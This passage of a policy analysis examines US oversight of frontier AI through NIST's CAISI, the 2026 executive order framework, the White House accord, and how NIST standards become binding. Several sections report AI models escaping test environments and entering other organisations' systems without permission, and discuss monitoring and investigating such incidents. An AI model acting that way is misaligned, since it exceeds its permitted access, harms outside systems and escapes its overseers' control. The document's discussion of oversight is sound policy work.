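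The officials had 60 days to complete two tasks, one of which was to develop a classified measure of hacking ability, with a threshold above which the NSA's director designates a model as "covered". The Federal Register text does not include NIST's director among the people the NSA's director should consult about this. Because the threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, a model that was excellent at designing toxins but poor at hacking would fall outside the programme, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

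The other task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It would let them do three things:

- ask the government whether a model they were still developing counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality, intellectual property and security;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that would get the model early, so that they could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

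The 30 days come before the model's release to these partners, who may get it well before the public does. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that gave the government a week would still comply with the order.

Trump's express denial that the order authorises mandatory licensing made little legal difference. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that courts would quickly block any permit system without a plausible statutory basis. The order mentions punishment only for people who misuse AI, directing the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers.

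### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026 a White House official said that the framework had been complete by its deadline, but would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that staff went over it the next day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. But Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that the public and much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covered, what its thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

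Smaller developers were unhappy about this for a practical reason. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join a programme they had not read. People familiar with the plans expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, so CAISI's agreements may have served as a model. It is unknown whether CAISI's staff do any of the testing under the framework.

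The White House had still not published the framework in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some unresolved questions, including whether a developer that joins may still share its models with foreign governments. British officials would want to know, because their institute took part in the early American tests. Since the measuring process is classified, outsiders also cannot tell how many models the NSA's director has designated, or whether any developer has declined to take part.

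Several critics doubt that a developer can really decline. In June, while officials were still drafting the framework, the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its Fable 5 model. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

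On the same day, the Foundation for American Innovation published the essay *What Should Be Done* (2026), which argued that the order had in practice set up compulsory approval for the most advanced models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank on the other side of American politics, reached much the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and called the framework voluntary "in name only".

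The critics are right that developers face pressure to agree to testing, but CAISI cannot penalise a refusal. The pressure comes from the risk that another part of the government will use a power that Congress granted for a different purpose, or will treat the company less well as a supplier. This may get CAISI more models to test, but it also makes access depend on how much a company worries about the White House at a given moment, which an administration can change without changing any rule.

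### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page document sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The company first monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then also assesses the controls. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all three and makes sure that the company acts on the findings.

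The clause about hacking was clearly a response to incidents at AI companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump told reporters it was "morally binding". Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

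No report from any of the four layers goes to the government. The outside auditor is the closest thing to a supervisor, but it works for the company and reports its findings to the company's board. A developer could perhaps invite CAISI to be its evaluator, since the accord leaves the choice open, but CAISI would then be checking the company's controls as well as its models.

The list of signatories also differs from the list of companies that have agreed to testing.

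| Company | Testing agreement announced by NIST | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024, since renegotiated | Yes |
| Anthropic | August 2024, since renegotiated | Yes |
| Google | May 2026, through Google DeepMind | Yes |
| xAI | May 2026 | Yes |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | No |
| Meta | Not in either announcement | Yes |
| Nvidia | Not in either announcement | Yes |

Four companies appear on both lists, but nothing NIST or the White House has published connects the accord to their agreements with CAISI. One of these companies could therefore break every promise in the accord without affecting its agreement.

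### Speed, candour and the gaps

One argument for voluntary access is speed. Trump's officials designed their framework in 60 days, while a bill would have had to pass both houses of Congress before regulators could write rules under it. CAISI can also renegotiate an agreement when the technology changes, as it did with OpenAI and Anthropic. A testing rule written in 2024 would probably have included little about agents that work unattended for a day, and an agency could have taken years to amend it.

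One argument for testing by agreement is that it encourages candour. A company that expects a fine will have lawyers review its answers and will be reluctant to hand over a model with its safeguards removed. If the testers cannot punish it, the company has less to lose by showing them its worst results. NIST's report that developers frequently supply models without safeguards supports this argument, as does OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent. This evidence is limited because NIST and OpenAI both have reasons to present the arrangement as a success, and outsiders cannot see what developers have held back.

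Developers' candour also depends on what the rest of the government does with CAISI's findings. The use restriction that Congress wrote for the Cybersecurity Framework probably does not cover CAISI's evaluations, and the agreements' terms on use are secret. After the action against Anthropic, a developer's lawyers might reasonably advise it to show CAISI less. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how that action might affect companies' compliance with the voluntary programme.

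It also warned that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the government defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. The first gap is the hardest to close by agreement, because developers that have cut corners on safety have more reason to refuse testing than those that are proud of their safety work. As a result, CAISI may never test the models that most need it.

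Trump could close the other two gaps without a statute by extending the threshold to biological and chemical risks and asking developers for 60 days instead of 30, although developers could still refuse. The research service also warned that testing, whether voluntary or compulsory, gathers sensitive details about the most powerful models on government computers, which makes those computers an attractive target for spies and criminals.

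Even full participation would leave much of a developer's conduct unexamined, because the known parts of the agreements concern a model around the time of its release. In Anthropic's four cases, the models escaped from test environments. If a model accidentally escaped this way at a company that had agreed to give CAISI every new model 30 days before release, it could enter other people's systems before CAISI's staff had seen it.

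## How voluntary NIST standards become binding through others

NIST cannot enforce its standards, but other bodies can adopt them and attach their own penalties. The Commerce Secretary can do this for federal agencies, government buyers can do it in contracts, and regulators and state legislatures can do it for the companies under their authority. A company may therefore have to follow a NIST document even if it has signed nothing with CAISI.

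### Encryption standards for federal computers

Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) are technical standards for federal agencies' computer systems. NIST writes them under 15 U.S.C. § 278g-3. It consults other agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. After inviting public comment, NIST sends each standard to the Commerce Secretary and recommends how far to make it compulsory. The standards may not require a specific product or technical solution.

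The Secretary has the power to make the standard binding under section 11331 of title 40 of the U.S. Code. The Secretary has six months to decide on a proposed standard, and must make it compulsory to the extent that the efficiency or security of federal information systems requires. Minimum security requirements are always compulsory. The president can reject or change a standard but cannot delegate that decision. The Secretary's power covers systems that contractors run for an agency, but not national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or military command.

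The best-known example is FIPS 140, which covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. NIST published the first edition in 1994 and the second in 2001. In August 2015 it asked for comments on basing a third edition on two international standards that had themselves been developed from FIPS 140. Seventeen laboratories, manufacturers, individuals and others replied. According to NIST's summary in the Federal Register (2019), eleven supported a revised standard and one opposed it. Seven worried that researchers and small organisations would have to pay for the international text, whereas NIST's own was free. The Secretary of Commerce approved FIPS 140-3 on 22 March 2019, and testing began in September 2020.

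A company that makes encrypted hard drives and wants to sell them to the Department of Veterans Affairs would then go through four steps:

1. The company pays an independent laboratory that NIST has accredited to test the drive's cryptographic module.
2. The laboratory sends a report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. It also pays a fee, and according to NIST's *Modules In Process List* the review does not start until it has paid.
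3. If the module passes, the programme issues a certificate that stays active for five years. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) lists one for the encryption library of the Go programming language, which runs until 12 November 2031.
4. The department's buyers look for the certificate before they sign a contract. NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as if nobody had encrypted it.

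NIST does not give the manufacturer orders at any of these steps. The company could skip the tests and sell its drives to everyone else. The legal duty falls on the department, which cannot waive it because Congress dropped the waiver provision in 2002, as NIST has explained. Inspectors general or outside auditors check each agency's information security every year, and NIST has no power to punish an agency that falls short.

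FIPS 140-3 also affects companies that never sell to the government. NIST noted in 2019 that the standard would influence the wider market because so many organisations deal with federal agencies. A manufacturer that has paid for validation will often put the same module in all its products.

The weakness of this system is that it is slow. In July 2026, FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that clears cloud services for government use, counted 614 modules that had completed FIPS 140-3 certification, 285 under review and 234 in laboratory testing. On 21 September, certificates under the old standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to "historical" status (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). Cloud suppliers without a new certificate could switch to another approved module, keep the old one, or move early to a module still under review. FedRAMP told them to record either of the last two choices as a vulnerability.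 It called the backlog a NIST matter and left the decision to the suppliers.

OpenSSL, a free encryption library that much software relies on, shows how long the wait can be. Its developers added encryption designed to resist quantum computers in April 2025. The matching certificate arrived about 19 months later, in November 2026, according to *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026). In the meantime, anyone outside the regulated sectors could use the new encryption. Even after the certificate, a government customer may have to wait for its software supplier to build the validated version into a product.

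### Buying AI for the government

An agency can also make NIST's work binding by contract, which takes less time than a FIPS. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, runs USAi, a platform where federal staff can try and adopt AI models. NIST announced a memorandum of understanding between CAISI and GSA on 18 March 2026 in *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*.

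Under the memorandum, GSA evaluates the models using tools and advice on method from CAISI. According to GSA, CAISI helps it choose benchmarks, interpret the scores and test models in real federal work. The two will also develop guidelines and checklists that other agencies can use before they deploy an AI system, and tools for measuring its performance afterwards. Neither agency announced a minimum score or any right for CAISI to keep a model off the platform.

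GSA could go further without a new statute. For example, it could write a contract clause requiring a supplier to test its AI agent by CAISI's method before every major update. A supplier that signed could lose the contract if it skipped the tests. If it knowingly lied about them to get paid, it could also face a suit under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages. GSA and the Justice Department, not CAISI, would be responsible for acting on a breach.

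OMB could spread such a clause across the government. Its memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22 already instruct agencies on using and buying AI, and GSA's *AI strategies and compliance plan* is one agency's response. If OMB told every agency to follow CAISI's checklists, officials would have to comply, and the requirement would affect developers through their sales to the government. But the instruction would apply only to what the government buys, so a developer could keep a different version of its agent for private customers.

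### Other agencies' rules

A regulator with its own rulemaking powers can write a NIST document into its rules, a method known as incorporation by reference. A federal regulation can normally incorporate only a particular edition, so if NIST revises the document, companies' duties stay the same until the regulator amends its rule. This prevents NIST from changing the law on its own, but it also leaves old text in force.

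Agencies can also make NIST guidance binding through purchasing rules, and they can choose which edition applies. NIST wrote Special Publication 800-171 as guidance on protecting sensitive government information that contractors hold on their own computers. The Defense Department requires contractors with such information to follow it, including its requirement for encryption validated under FIPS 140. A small firm that machines aircraft parts may therefore need an encryption module with a NIST certificate, even though the firm has no dealings with NIST. In May 2024, when NIST was about to publish a new edition, the department told its contracting officers to keep using the old one.

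Congress set up a more elaborate arrangement for voting machines in the Help America Vote Act of 2002. NIST's director chairs a committee that helps draft technical guidelines, and the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a small federal agency, decides whether to adopt them. NIST also evaluates private test laboratories and recommends which ones to accredit, but the EAC decides. The EAC then certifies machines that pass the laboratories' tests, and can later withdraw a certificate. The guidelines are voluntary for the states, which run elections. But many states require federal testing or certification before a machine can be used, so manufacturers have little choice but to follow the guidelines there.

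The change from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3 tested this division of labour. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) requires voting machines to use cryptographic modules with active certificates. Some manufacturers had designed machines around modules whose certificates were active when they began but would expire before the EAC finished its work, and those modules could not be reviewed again under FIPS 140-2. On 23 June 2026 the EAC's programme director set out a temporary solution in a memorandum, *Use of Historical Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-2 Cryptographic Modules*.

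The EAC will consider historical modules case by case for machines submitted before 1 January 2027. The manufacturer must justify its choice in writing, the laboratory must give an opinion, and the EAC decides "in coordination with NIST". The EAC will not accept modules with revoked certificates. NIST and its Canadian partner control a certificate's status, and the EAC decides how that status affects voting machines.

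AI developers have no equivalent of the EAC. Where their statutes allow, the Food and Drug Administration could use a NIST standard to regulate an AI system that diagnoses patients, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could use one to regulate a system that trades shares. Neither agency has authority over a general-purpose model merely because it is very capable.

### Credit under state law

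State legislatures can reward companies for following a NIST document without requiring them to. In 2018, Ohio gave companies a defence against some data breach lawsuits if their security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Colorado and Texas later applied the idea to AI.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to use reasonable care when AI influenced important decisions about people, such as hiring. A company could show reasonable care by running a risk management programme consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). This would have given a voluntary guide weight in court, but the state replaced the law before enforcing it.

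Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for Colorado's AI Act on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Lowenstein Sandler reported that the state's attorney general had confirmed he would not enforce the old law in the meantime. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme and the affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, so it no longer gives credit for following NIST's framework.

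Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires developers to give their business customers documents on a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Those customers must tell consumers when they use such a system for an important decision, and explain an adverse outcome within 30 days. Companies can comply without consulting NIST's framework.

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits people from developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, including unlawful discrimination and inciting self-harm or crime. The state attorney general can demand information after a complaint and seek penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that a company cannot correct.

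The law mentions NIST in a narrow defence. A company is not liable if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement to the AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognised framework. Compliance alone is not enough, and a company can get the same protection without following any framework if it finds the violation through testing or customer feedback. The law therefore gives companies only a small incentive to follow the Profile.

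The Texas statute refers to the "most recent version" of the Profile, so NIST can change what the defence requires without a vote of the state legislature. A president could therefore change a condition of the defence by telling NIST to rewrite the Profile. Defendants can use another framework instead, which limits the effect.

A California law enacted in September 2025 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards. The state can seek a penalty if a developer violates its own framework. A developer that promises in its framework to follow CAISI's testing guidelines could therefore be penalized if it stopped, but it could avoid that risk by promising less.

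State routes also depend on the federal government allowing them. Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that challenges state AI laws. When Governor Greg Abbott signed Texas's AI act in June 2025, he wrote that he would instruct state agencies to protect the state's federal funding if federal law prohibited such rules.

### What exists for AI agents

CAISI began its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. ANSI, the private body that coordinates American standards work, describes the initiative's three parts in *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). CAISI is to (1) help industry write standards for agents and promote American leadership in international standards bodies, (2) support open-source protocols, the conventions that let agents work with other software, and (3) advance research on agents' security and identity. Identity matters because a bank, for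 example, needs to know whose agent is asking to move money and what its owner has allowed it to do.

The initiative began with plans for research, guidelines, listening sessions and requests for information. When CAISI published its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation in May, its list of NIST publications still included no finished standard for agents. Industry is to lead on standards and outside developers on protocols, so CAISI will not control the final text of either.

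NIST AI 800-4, another CAISI publication from 2026, covers the monitoring of AI systems after their release. This matters for agents because testers cannot foresee every situation an agent will meet in months of unattended work. CAISI's staff held workshops with practitioners and reviewed the research literature, then described current monitoring practices and their difficulties. The report is useful groundwork, but it is a survey of problems, so someone would have to turn its findings into requirements that an inspector could check before a regulator could copy much of it into a rule.

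Several bodies could make even a simple standard binding, by considerably different routes. For example, CAISI or an industry body might write a standard that requires every AI agent to log its actions and stop when its user tells it to.

| Who could adopt the standard | Who would have to follow it | What would happen if they did not |
|---|---|---|
| The Commerce Secretary, as a FIPS | Federal agencies, and contractors running systems for them | The agency could not properly use the agent, and its supplier would lose the business |
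| GSA or another federal buyer, in a contract | The supplier that signed | It could lose the contract or owe damages |
| A regulator such as the Food and Drug Administration, in a rule | Companies in that regulator's field | The regulator could use its existing penalties |
| A state legislature, in a statute | Companies doing business in that state | They could face fines, or lose a legal defence |

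An AI agent that sorts an agency's email or processes benefit claims is almost certainly part of a federal information system, even if a contractor runs it. If NIST had a security standard ready for such agents, the Secretary could therefore make it compulsory immediately. The Secretary could not exempt a developer because the White House favored it, although the president could modify the standard for everyone.

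The FIPS 140 model of testing would fit AI agents less well, because a certificate applies to a particular version of a module and software changes constantly. FedRAMP has had to write a policy for cloud suppliers that cannot use validated encryption and install the latest security patches at the same time. AI agents change even faster. If OpenAI had needed a new certificate for its one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent, it would have had to delay the repair or release it uncertified. A standard for how developers test and update their agents would avoid some of this trouble, but it would be harder to check in a laboratory.

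### Incidents, halts and private customers

These routes work best on companies that want something from the adopting body, such as a sale or a certificate. Most of the largest American AI developers want to sell to the federal government, so a well-written contract clause could influence much of the industry. It would have the least influence on developers that sell only to private customers or publish their models for anyone to download.

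Even for government suppliers, the clauses would usually cover the product and not the laboratory where the company develops it. Anthropic's sales to the government did not make the test environments from which its models escaped federal information systems, so a FIPS would not have applied to them. A contract would have required a report only if its drafters had asked for reports of incidents in the company's own research. Texas law would probably not have helped either, because its main prohibitions depend on intent, and the attorney general cannot seek penalties over an AI system that nobody has deployed.

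A 2025 California law requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office. The law uses the state's own definition of an incident, and the reports do not go to CAISI. CAISI could improve the reports by publishing a good format for them, but it would still depend on the state to share them.

None of the bodies in the table could quickly stop a dangerous model everywhere by adopting a NIST standard. GSA could remove it from USAi within hours, but private customers would keep using it. The validation programme can revoke a module's certificate, which bars the module from new voting machines but does not switch it off in an office or a bank. In Texas, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, and an agent breaking into other people's computers could do a lot of damage in that time.

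## Cases in which NIST itself has held stronger powers

NIST's general functions give it no power over companies, but Congress has added such powers for particular purposes in other statutes. NIST can subpoena evidence after a building collapses, and it has written binding rules for bolt makers, chip makers and universities. A measurement agency can therefore legally hold compulsory powers. How NIST used these powers, and whether it kept them, is a guide to what CAISI could expect.

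### Investigating building failures

NIST's engineers investigated structural failures for decades without the right to demand evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Surfside Building Collapse* (2021) lists several cases, including the hotel walkways that fell in Kansas City in 1981. In 1985 Congress passed a statute specifically for these investigations, but it did not grant subpoena power.

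After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sent a team of engineers, mostly volunteers, who reached the World Trade Center site almost a month after the towers fell. Witnesses at a hearing in March 2002 complained that the team had trouble getting access to the site and to building records, and that workers had disposed of evidence too early, according to the House Committee on Science's *The Investigation of the World Trade Center Collapse* (2006). No federal agency had specific authority to prevent these problems.

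Congress responded with the *National Construction Safety Team Act* (2002). It lets NIST's director send a team, within 48 hours if practicable, after any building failure that kills many people or could have. The team may enter the site, inspect records, and test the building's components and remove them. The director may also subpoena witnesses and documents from anywhere in the country. The act thus gives NIST two of the five supervisory powers, the power to compel information and the power to inspect or test without consent.

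NIST cannot punish anyone who refuses a subpoena. The Attorney General has to sue on the director's behalf, and a judge can then treat continued refusal as contempt of court. *National Construction Safety Teams* (2003), NIST's own rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, also sets a cautious procedure. The lead investigator normally asks for evidence in writing and then negotiates. The director issues a subpoena only if that fails and the Commerce Department's general counsel agrees. The director can skip the early steps if someone may destroy the evidence. If an owner refuses to let the team in, the director may ask the Justice Department to seek a warrant.

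Congress modelled these powers on those of the National Transportation Safety Board, and like the board, NIST cannot turn its recommendations into rules. The Act expressly gives it no authority to require anyone to adopt a building code. Nor does NIST look for fault or negligence, as it explains in *What is the National Construction Safety Team (NCST) Act?*

Under the U.S. Code's *Structural failures* (2024), nobody may use any part of a team's report in a lawsuit for damages. This protection is narrower than the restriction Congress later wrote for the Cybersecurity Framework, because it does not stop a regulator from acting on the report. It also does not cover the owner's original documents, which the victims' lawyers can still seek in court.

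### The World Trade Center and the Station nightclub

NIST had already appointed a World Trade Center team in August 2002, and Congress applied the new powers to the team's work. About 200 people took part, and FEMA paid $16 million. The team interviewed more than a thousand people and analysed 236 pieces of steel from the wreckage.

Evidence arrived slowly even though NIST could now issue subpoenas. The National Construction Safety Team Advisory Committee's *2003 Report to Congress* (2003) described significant gaps in the data for almost every part of the investigation through most of that year. New York City held recordings of emergency calls and transcripts of about 500 interviews with Fire Department staff. NIST obtained access through an agreement under which its investigators read the material at the city's offices. In December, NIST's director, Arden Bement, told the advisory committee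 that the agency had received all the essential information.

The committee nevertheless advised NIST to use its subpoena power if it met such delays again. One member, Glenn Corbett, a professor of fire science, had called for that power before the U.S. House of Representatives in 2002. In 2005 he told the House Committee on Science that NIST had been reluctant to use it and had "waited for information to flow to them". He partly blamed cautious advice from NIST's lawyers. He described the agency's staff as "exceptional scientists and engineers, not detectives", and suggested moving responsibility for the Act to the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, which only investigates.

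Corbett was speaking for himself, and in 2003 the full committee had judged the investigation technically sound. The city may also have agreed to share its records partly because it knew a subpoena could follow. But his criticism is a warning for anyone who wants to give CAISI similar powers, since an agency used to voluntary cooperation may keep relying on it even after Congress gives it the power to compel.

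NIST issued 30 recommendations, which Corbett found too vague for the private organisations that write model building codes. One of these organisations, the International Code Council, later adopted several changes based on the investigation, including an extra stairway in very tall buildings. Its model code was the basis of building codes in 45 states in 2005. State and local officials enforce those codes, so NIST's findings eventually became binding without an order from NIST.

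In the investigation of the Station nightclub fire in Rhode Island, which killed 100 people in February 2003, the obstacle was a criminal investigation by the state's attorney general, who held much of the physical evidence. A NIST team must give way to criminal investigators, although it can continue its own work. Roughly 700 other items were in storage because of civil lawsuits. The committee expected that NIST would not get the evidence soon, and recommended studying how NIST teams could work alongside a criminal case. NIST finished its report in 2005.

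### Champlain Towers South

Part of Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey apartment building in Surfside, Florida, collapsed on 24 June 2021 and killed 98 people. NIST had six people at the site within days. But experts working for the parties to the civil lawsuits also collected samples, including sections of the foundations. According to NIST's *Sept. 29, 2022, Update* (2022), a Florida judge ordered those samples and their data to be handed over to NIST in July 2022, after the parties had resolved the lawsuits.

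In August 2022 Congress amended the 2002 Act. The U.S. Code now gives a NIST investigation priority over civil suits, though criminal cases still come first. The team must cooperate with the people suing where practicable.

NIST (2026) published the team's technical findings on 22 June, almost five years after the collapse. The team considered two dozen possible starting points and concluded that two connections between garage columns and the pool deck failed in early June 2021. Over the next three weeks, the load shifted to neighbouring connections that were too weak to carry it. The final report, with recommendations for building codes, is still to come.

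The team found "severe and widespread deviations" between the original design and the codes of the time. NIST's regulations leave other authorities to decide whether a building broke the law and who was to blame, but NIST investigators can still report that a design did not meet a technical standard. An AI investigator could likewise report that a developer had skipped a safety test without deciding whether the company was liable.

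### The Fastener Quality Act

NIST came closest to being an ordinary regulator of private industry when Congress gave it a part in regulating bolts. In the 1980s, congressional investigators found that dealers were selling weak bolts with the head markings of stronger ones. Some of these bolts were in military equipment. Buyers could not see the difference, and a failed bolt could bring down a crane or disable a vehicle.

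Under the Fastener Quality Act of November 1990, makers of many high-strength bolts, screws and nuts would have to get samples tested by an accredited laboratory before sale and put a registered mark on their products. NIST drafted the main rules for the Commerce Secretary. It could accredit the laboratories itself or approve private bodies to do so. The Patent and Trademark Office, also part of the Commerce Department, kept the register of marks.

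NIST had no inspectors of its own. Enforcement went to the department's Bureau of Export Administration, now the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), because it already had investigators for illegal exports. A violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $25,000, and the Justice Department could prosecute people who deliberately cheated.

NIST published the main regulations in September 1996, nearly six years after the Act. It then postponed the compliance date several times, partly because too few laboratories were accredited. Carmakers and fastener companies also argued that modern factories monitor production continuously and catch faults as they occur, so testing samples from each finished batch would add cost without making the bolts safer. Aircraft companies objected that the Federal Aviation Administration already approved their parts.

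Congress agreed with much of this. In August 1998 it delayed the rules again and exempted many aircraft fasteners. In June 1999, before the testing requirement had taken effect, it rewrote the Act to exempt fasteners made under recognised quality-control systems and to remove the general requirement for laboratory tests. It kept the ban on misrepresenting a fastener's strength and left the export bureau responsible for enforcement.

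The clearer lesson from this episode is that rules for a fast-moving industry can become outdated before they take effect. A similar rule for AI might require an accredited laboratory to test every new version of a model, and developers would very likely say that their own continuous testing was better. The episode is weaker evidence that NIST is a poor regulator, because Congress had chosen the testing method and NIST could not abandon it. The courts also did not find that a measurement agency could not write such rules.

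The AI version would also be harder to write. An engineer can pull a bolt until it breaks and compare the force with a number in a standard. AI testers have no comparable number for how likely an agent is to escape from a test environment.

### Conditions attached to money

NIST has also written rules that companies accept in return for federal money. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion to help companies build and expand semiconductor factories in the United States, and the Commerce Department put the office that ran the programme inside NIST. In September 2023 that office issued a rule to stop recipients from using the money to strengthen chip production in rival countries.

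A company that takes the money promises not to materially expand chip-making in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for 10 years. For an existing factory that makes advanced chips, the rule sets the limit at a 5% increase in capacity. The company must tell the department about significant transactions it plans in those countries. It also promises to avoid certain joint research and technology licensing with foreign entities of concern. The Commerce Secretary can demand the whole award back if the company breaks these promises.

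This matters to companies such as TSMC and Samsung, which have factories in China and received large awards. Chip makers that received no award had no obligations under the rule. The government can also give up its rights under an award. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, and Intel announced that the provisions for recovering the $2.2 billion already paid to the company would end.

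NIST controlled the programme only briefly. In March 2025 Trump gave responsibility for the CHIPS office to the US Investment Accelerator, a new body in the Commerce Department.

NIST's rules on inventions have lasted longer. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 generally lets universities and companies own what they invent with federal research money, but they must follow regulations that NIST now writes on the Commerce Secretary's behalf. A university must normally report an invention to the agency that funded the research within two months after the inventor tells the university's patent staff. It then has two years to decide whether to keep ownership.

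The agency that funded the research, not NIST, acts when the rules are broken. In *Campbell Plastics v. Brownlee* (2004), for example, a federal appeals court let the Army take ownership of an invention related to gas masks because the contractor had not reported it properly. Funding agencies can also require an owner to license an invention in some circumstances, such as when a health need is unmet. No agency had used this power when NIST proposed guidance on it in December 2023.

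### Flammable fabrics

Congress has also moved responsibility for safety rules out of the Commerce Department while keeping NIST's scientists involved. It passed the Flammable Fabrics Act in 1953 after people were badly burned in clothes that caught fire almost instantly. In 1967 it made the Commerce Secretary responsible for setting flammability standards for clothing and furnishings. The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, developed tests for the standards, and the Federal Trade Commission enforced them.

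The carpet standard of 1970 shows how the Bureau's scientific work supported the Secretary's regulation. A tester places a small fuel tablet on a piece of carpet, lights it, and measures how far the charring spreads. At least seven of eight samples must pass. The Bureau's scientists could establish that the tablet burned consistently and that the test distinguished carpets that spread a fire from those that did not. The Secretary's standard then made it illegal to sell carpets that failed.

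In October 1972 Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission, an independent agency that could set standards, ban products and seek penalties. In May 1973 the new agency took over the duties of the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission under the Flammable Fabrics Act. Supporters of an independent agency had argued that departments with other priorities, such as promoting business, would neglect safety.

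Congress left the laboratories at the Bureau and told the commission to use them as far as practicable and to pay for the work. The commission still uses the tablet test, and NIST still studies how household products burn. If Congress created an AI regulator on this model, the regulator could make the rules and pay CAISI for tests.

### Who enforced the rules

The five laws divide the work differently, but none of them left punishment to NIST.

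| Law | NIST's part | Who could act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| National Construction Safety Team Act | Demand evidence and enter property | The Attorney General, through the courts |
| Fastener Quality Act | Draft rules and accredit laboratories | The export bureau and the Justice Department |
| CHIPS and Science Act | Write conditions for companies that took grants | The Commerce Secretary, who could recover the grant |
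| Bayh-Dole Act | Write conditions for inventions | The agency that funded the research |
| Flammable Fabrics Act | Develop tests for the Secretary's standards | The Federal Trade Commission, then the Consumer Product Safety Commission |

NIST's compulsory powers have lasted best when they let it investigate failures or set terms for people who take federal money. The fastener law instead applied to companies that had neither suffered a disaster nor asked for a grant, and Congress cut it back before its main requirement took effect. These five laws suggest that Congress has usually chosen another enforcer, even when it trusted NIST with the technical work, but they are too few to prove that NIST could never run a scheme like the fastener law's.

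### An investigation power for AI

The building law would be the easiest to apply to AI. Under a similar law, the NIST director could subpoena the logs of an escaped agent instead of relying on the company to volunteer them. Investigators could copy records before the company's systems deleted them, and test the model involved even if the company objected. They might also work faster than the Champlain team, which could not repeat the tower's collapse. If they had the model and its test environment, they could run both repeatedly to see when the agent tried to break out.

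Congress would have to pass a new law for NIST to investigate AI incidents. The existing law covers building failures, so NIST could investigate a deadly fire at a data centre but not an AI agent's escape from the data centre's computers.

The law would also need to require developers to report incidents. A building collapse like the one in Surfside is rarely secret, but a developer may be the only one to know that its agent left a test environment. Without a duty to report, a company could avoid an investigation by staying silent, because a subpoena power is of little use if nobody knows what to ask about.

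Criminal cases could interfere with AI investigations more than they have with most building investigations. Breaking into a computer is often a crime, and investigators may not know at first whether a person told the AI agent to do it. If the new law copied the old one's priorities, the FBI could take the lead and hold the evidence, as Rhode Island's attorney general did after the nightclub fire. Congress could require prosecutors to share copies of digital logs, which are easier to share than physical evidence such as burnt foam.

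Recommendations would also have less effect in AI. When NIST proposes a change to building codes, organisations can revise the codes, states can adopt them, and local officials can refuse a permit. AI has standards committees, but general-purpose models have no equivalent of the local building inspector. Even if a NIST team explained exactly why an agent escaped, other developers could ignore the explanation.

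An investigation also starts too late to prevent the incident that prompted it. The 2002 Act does not let NIST close a similar tower that may be about to collapse, and an AI version of the law would not let CAISI stop a release unless Congress added that power.

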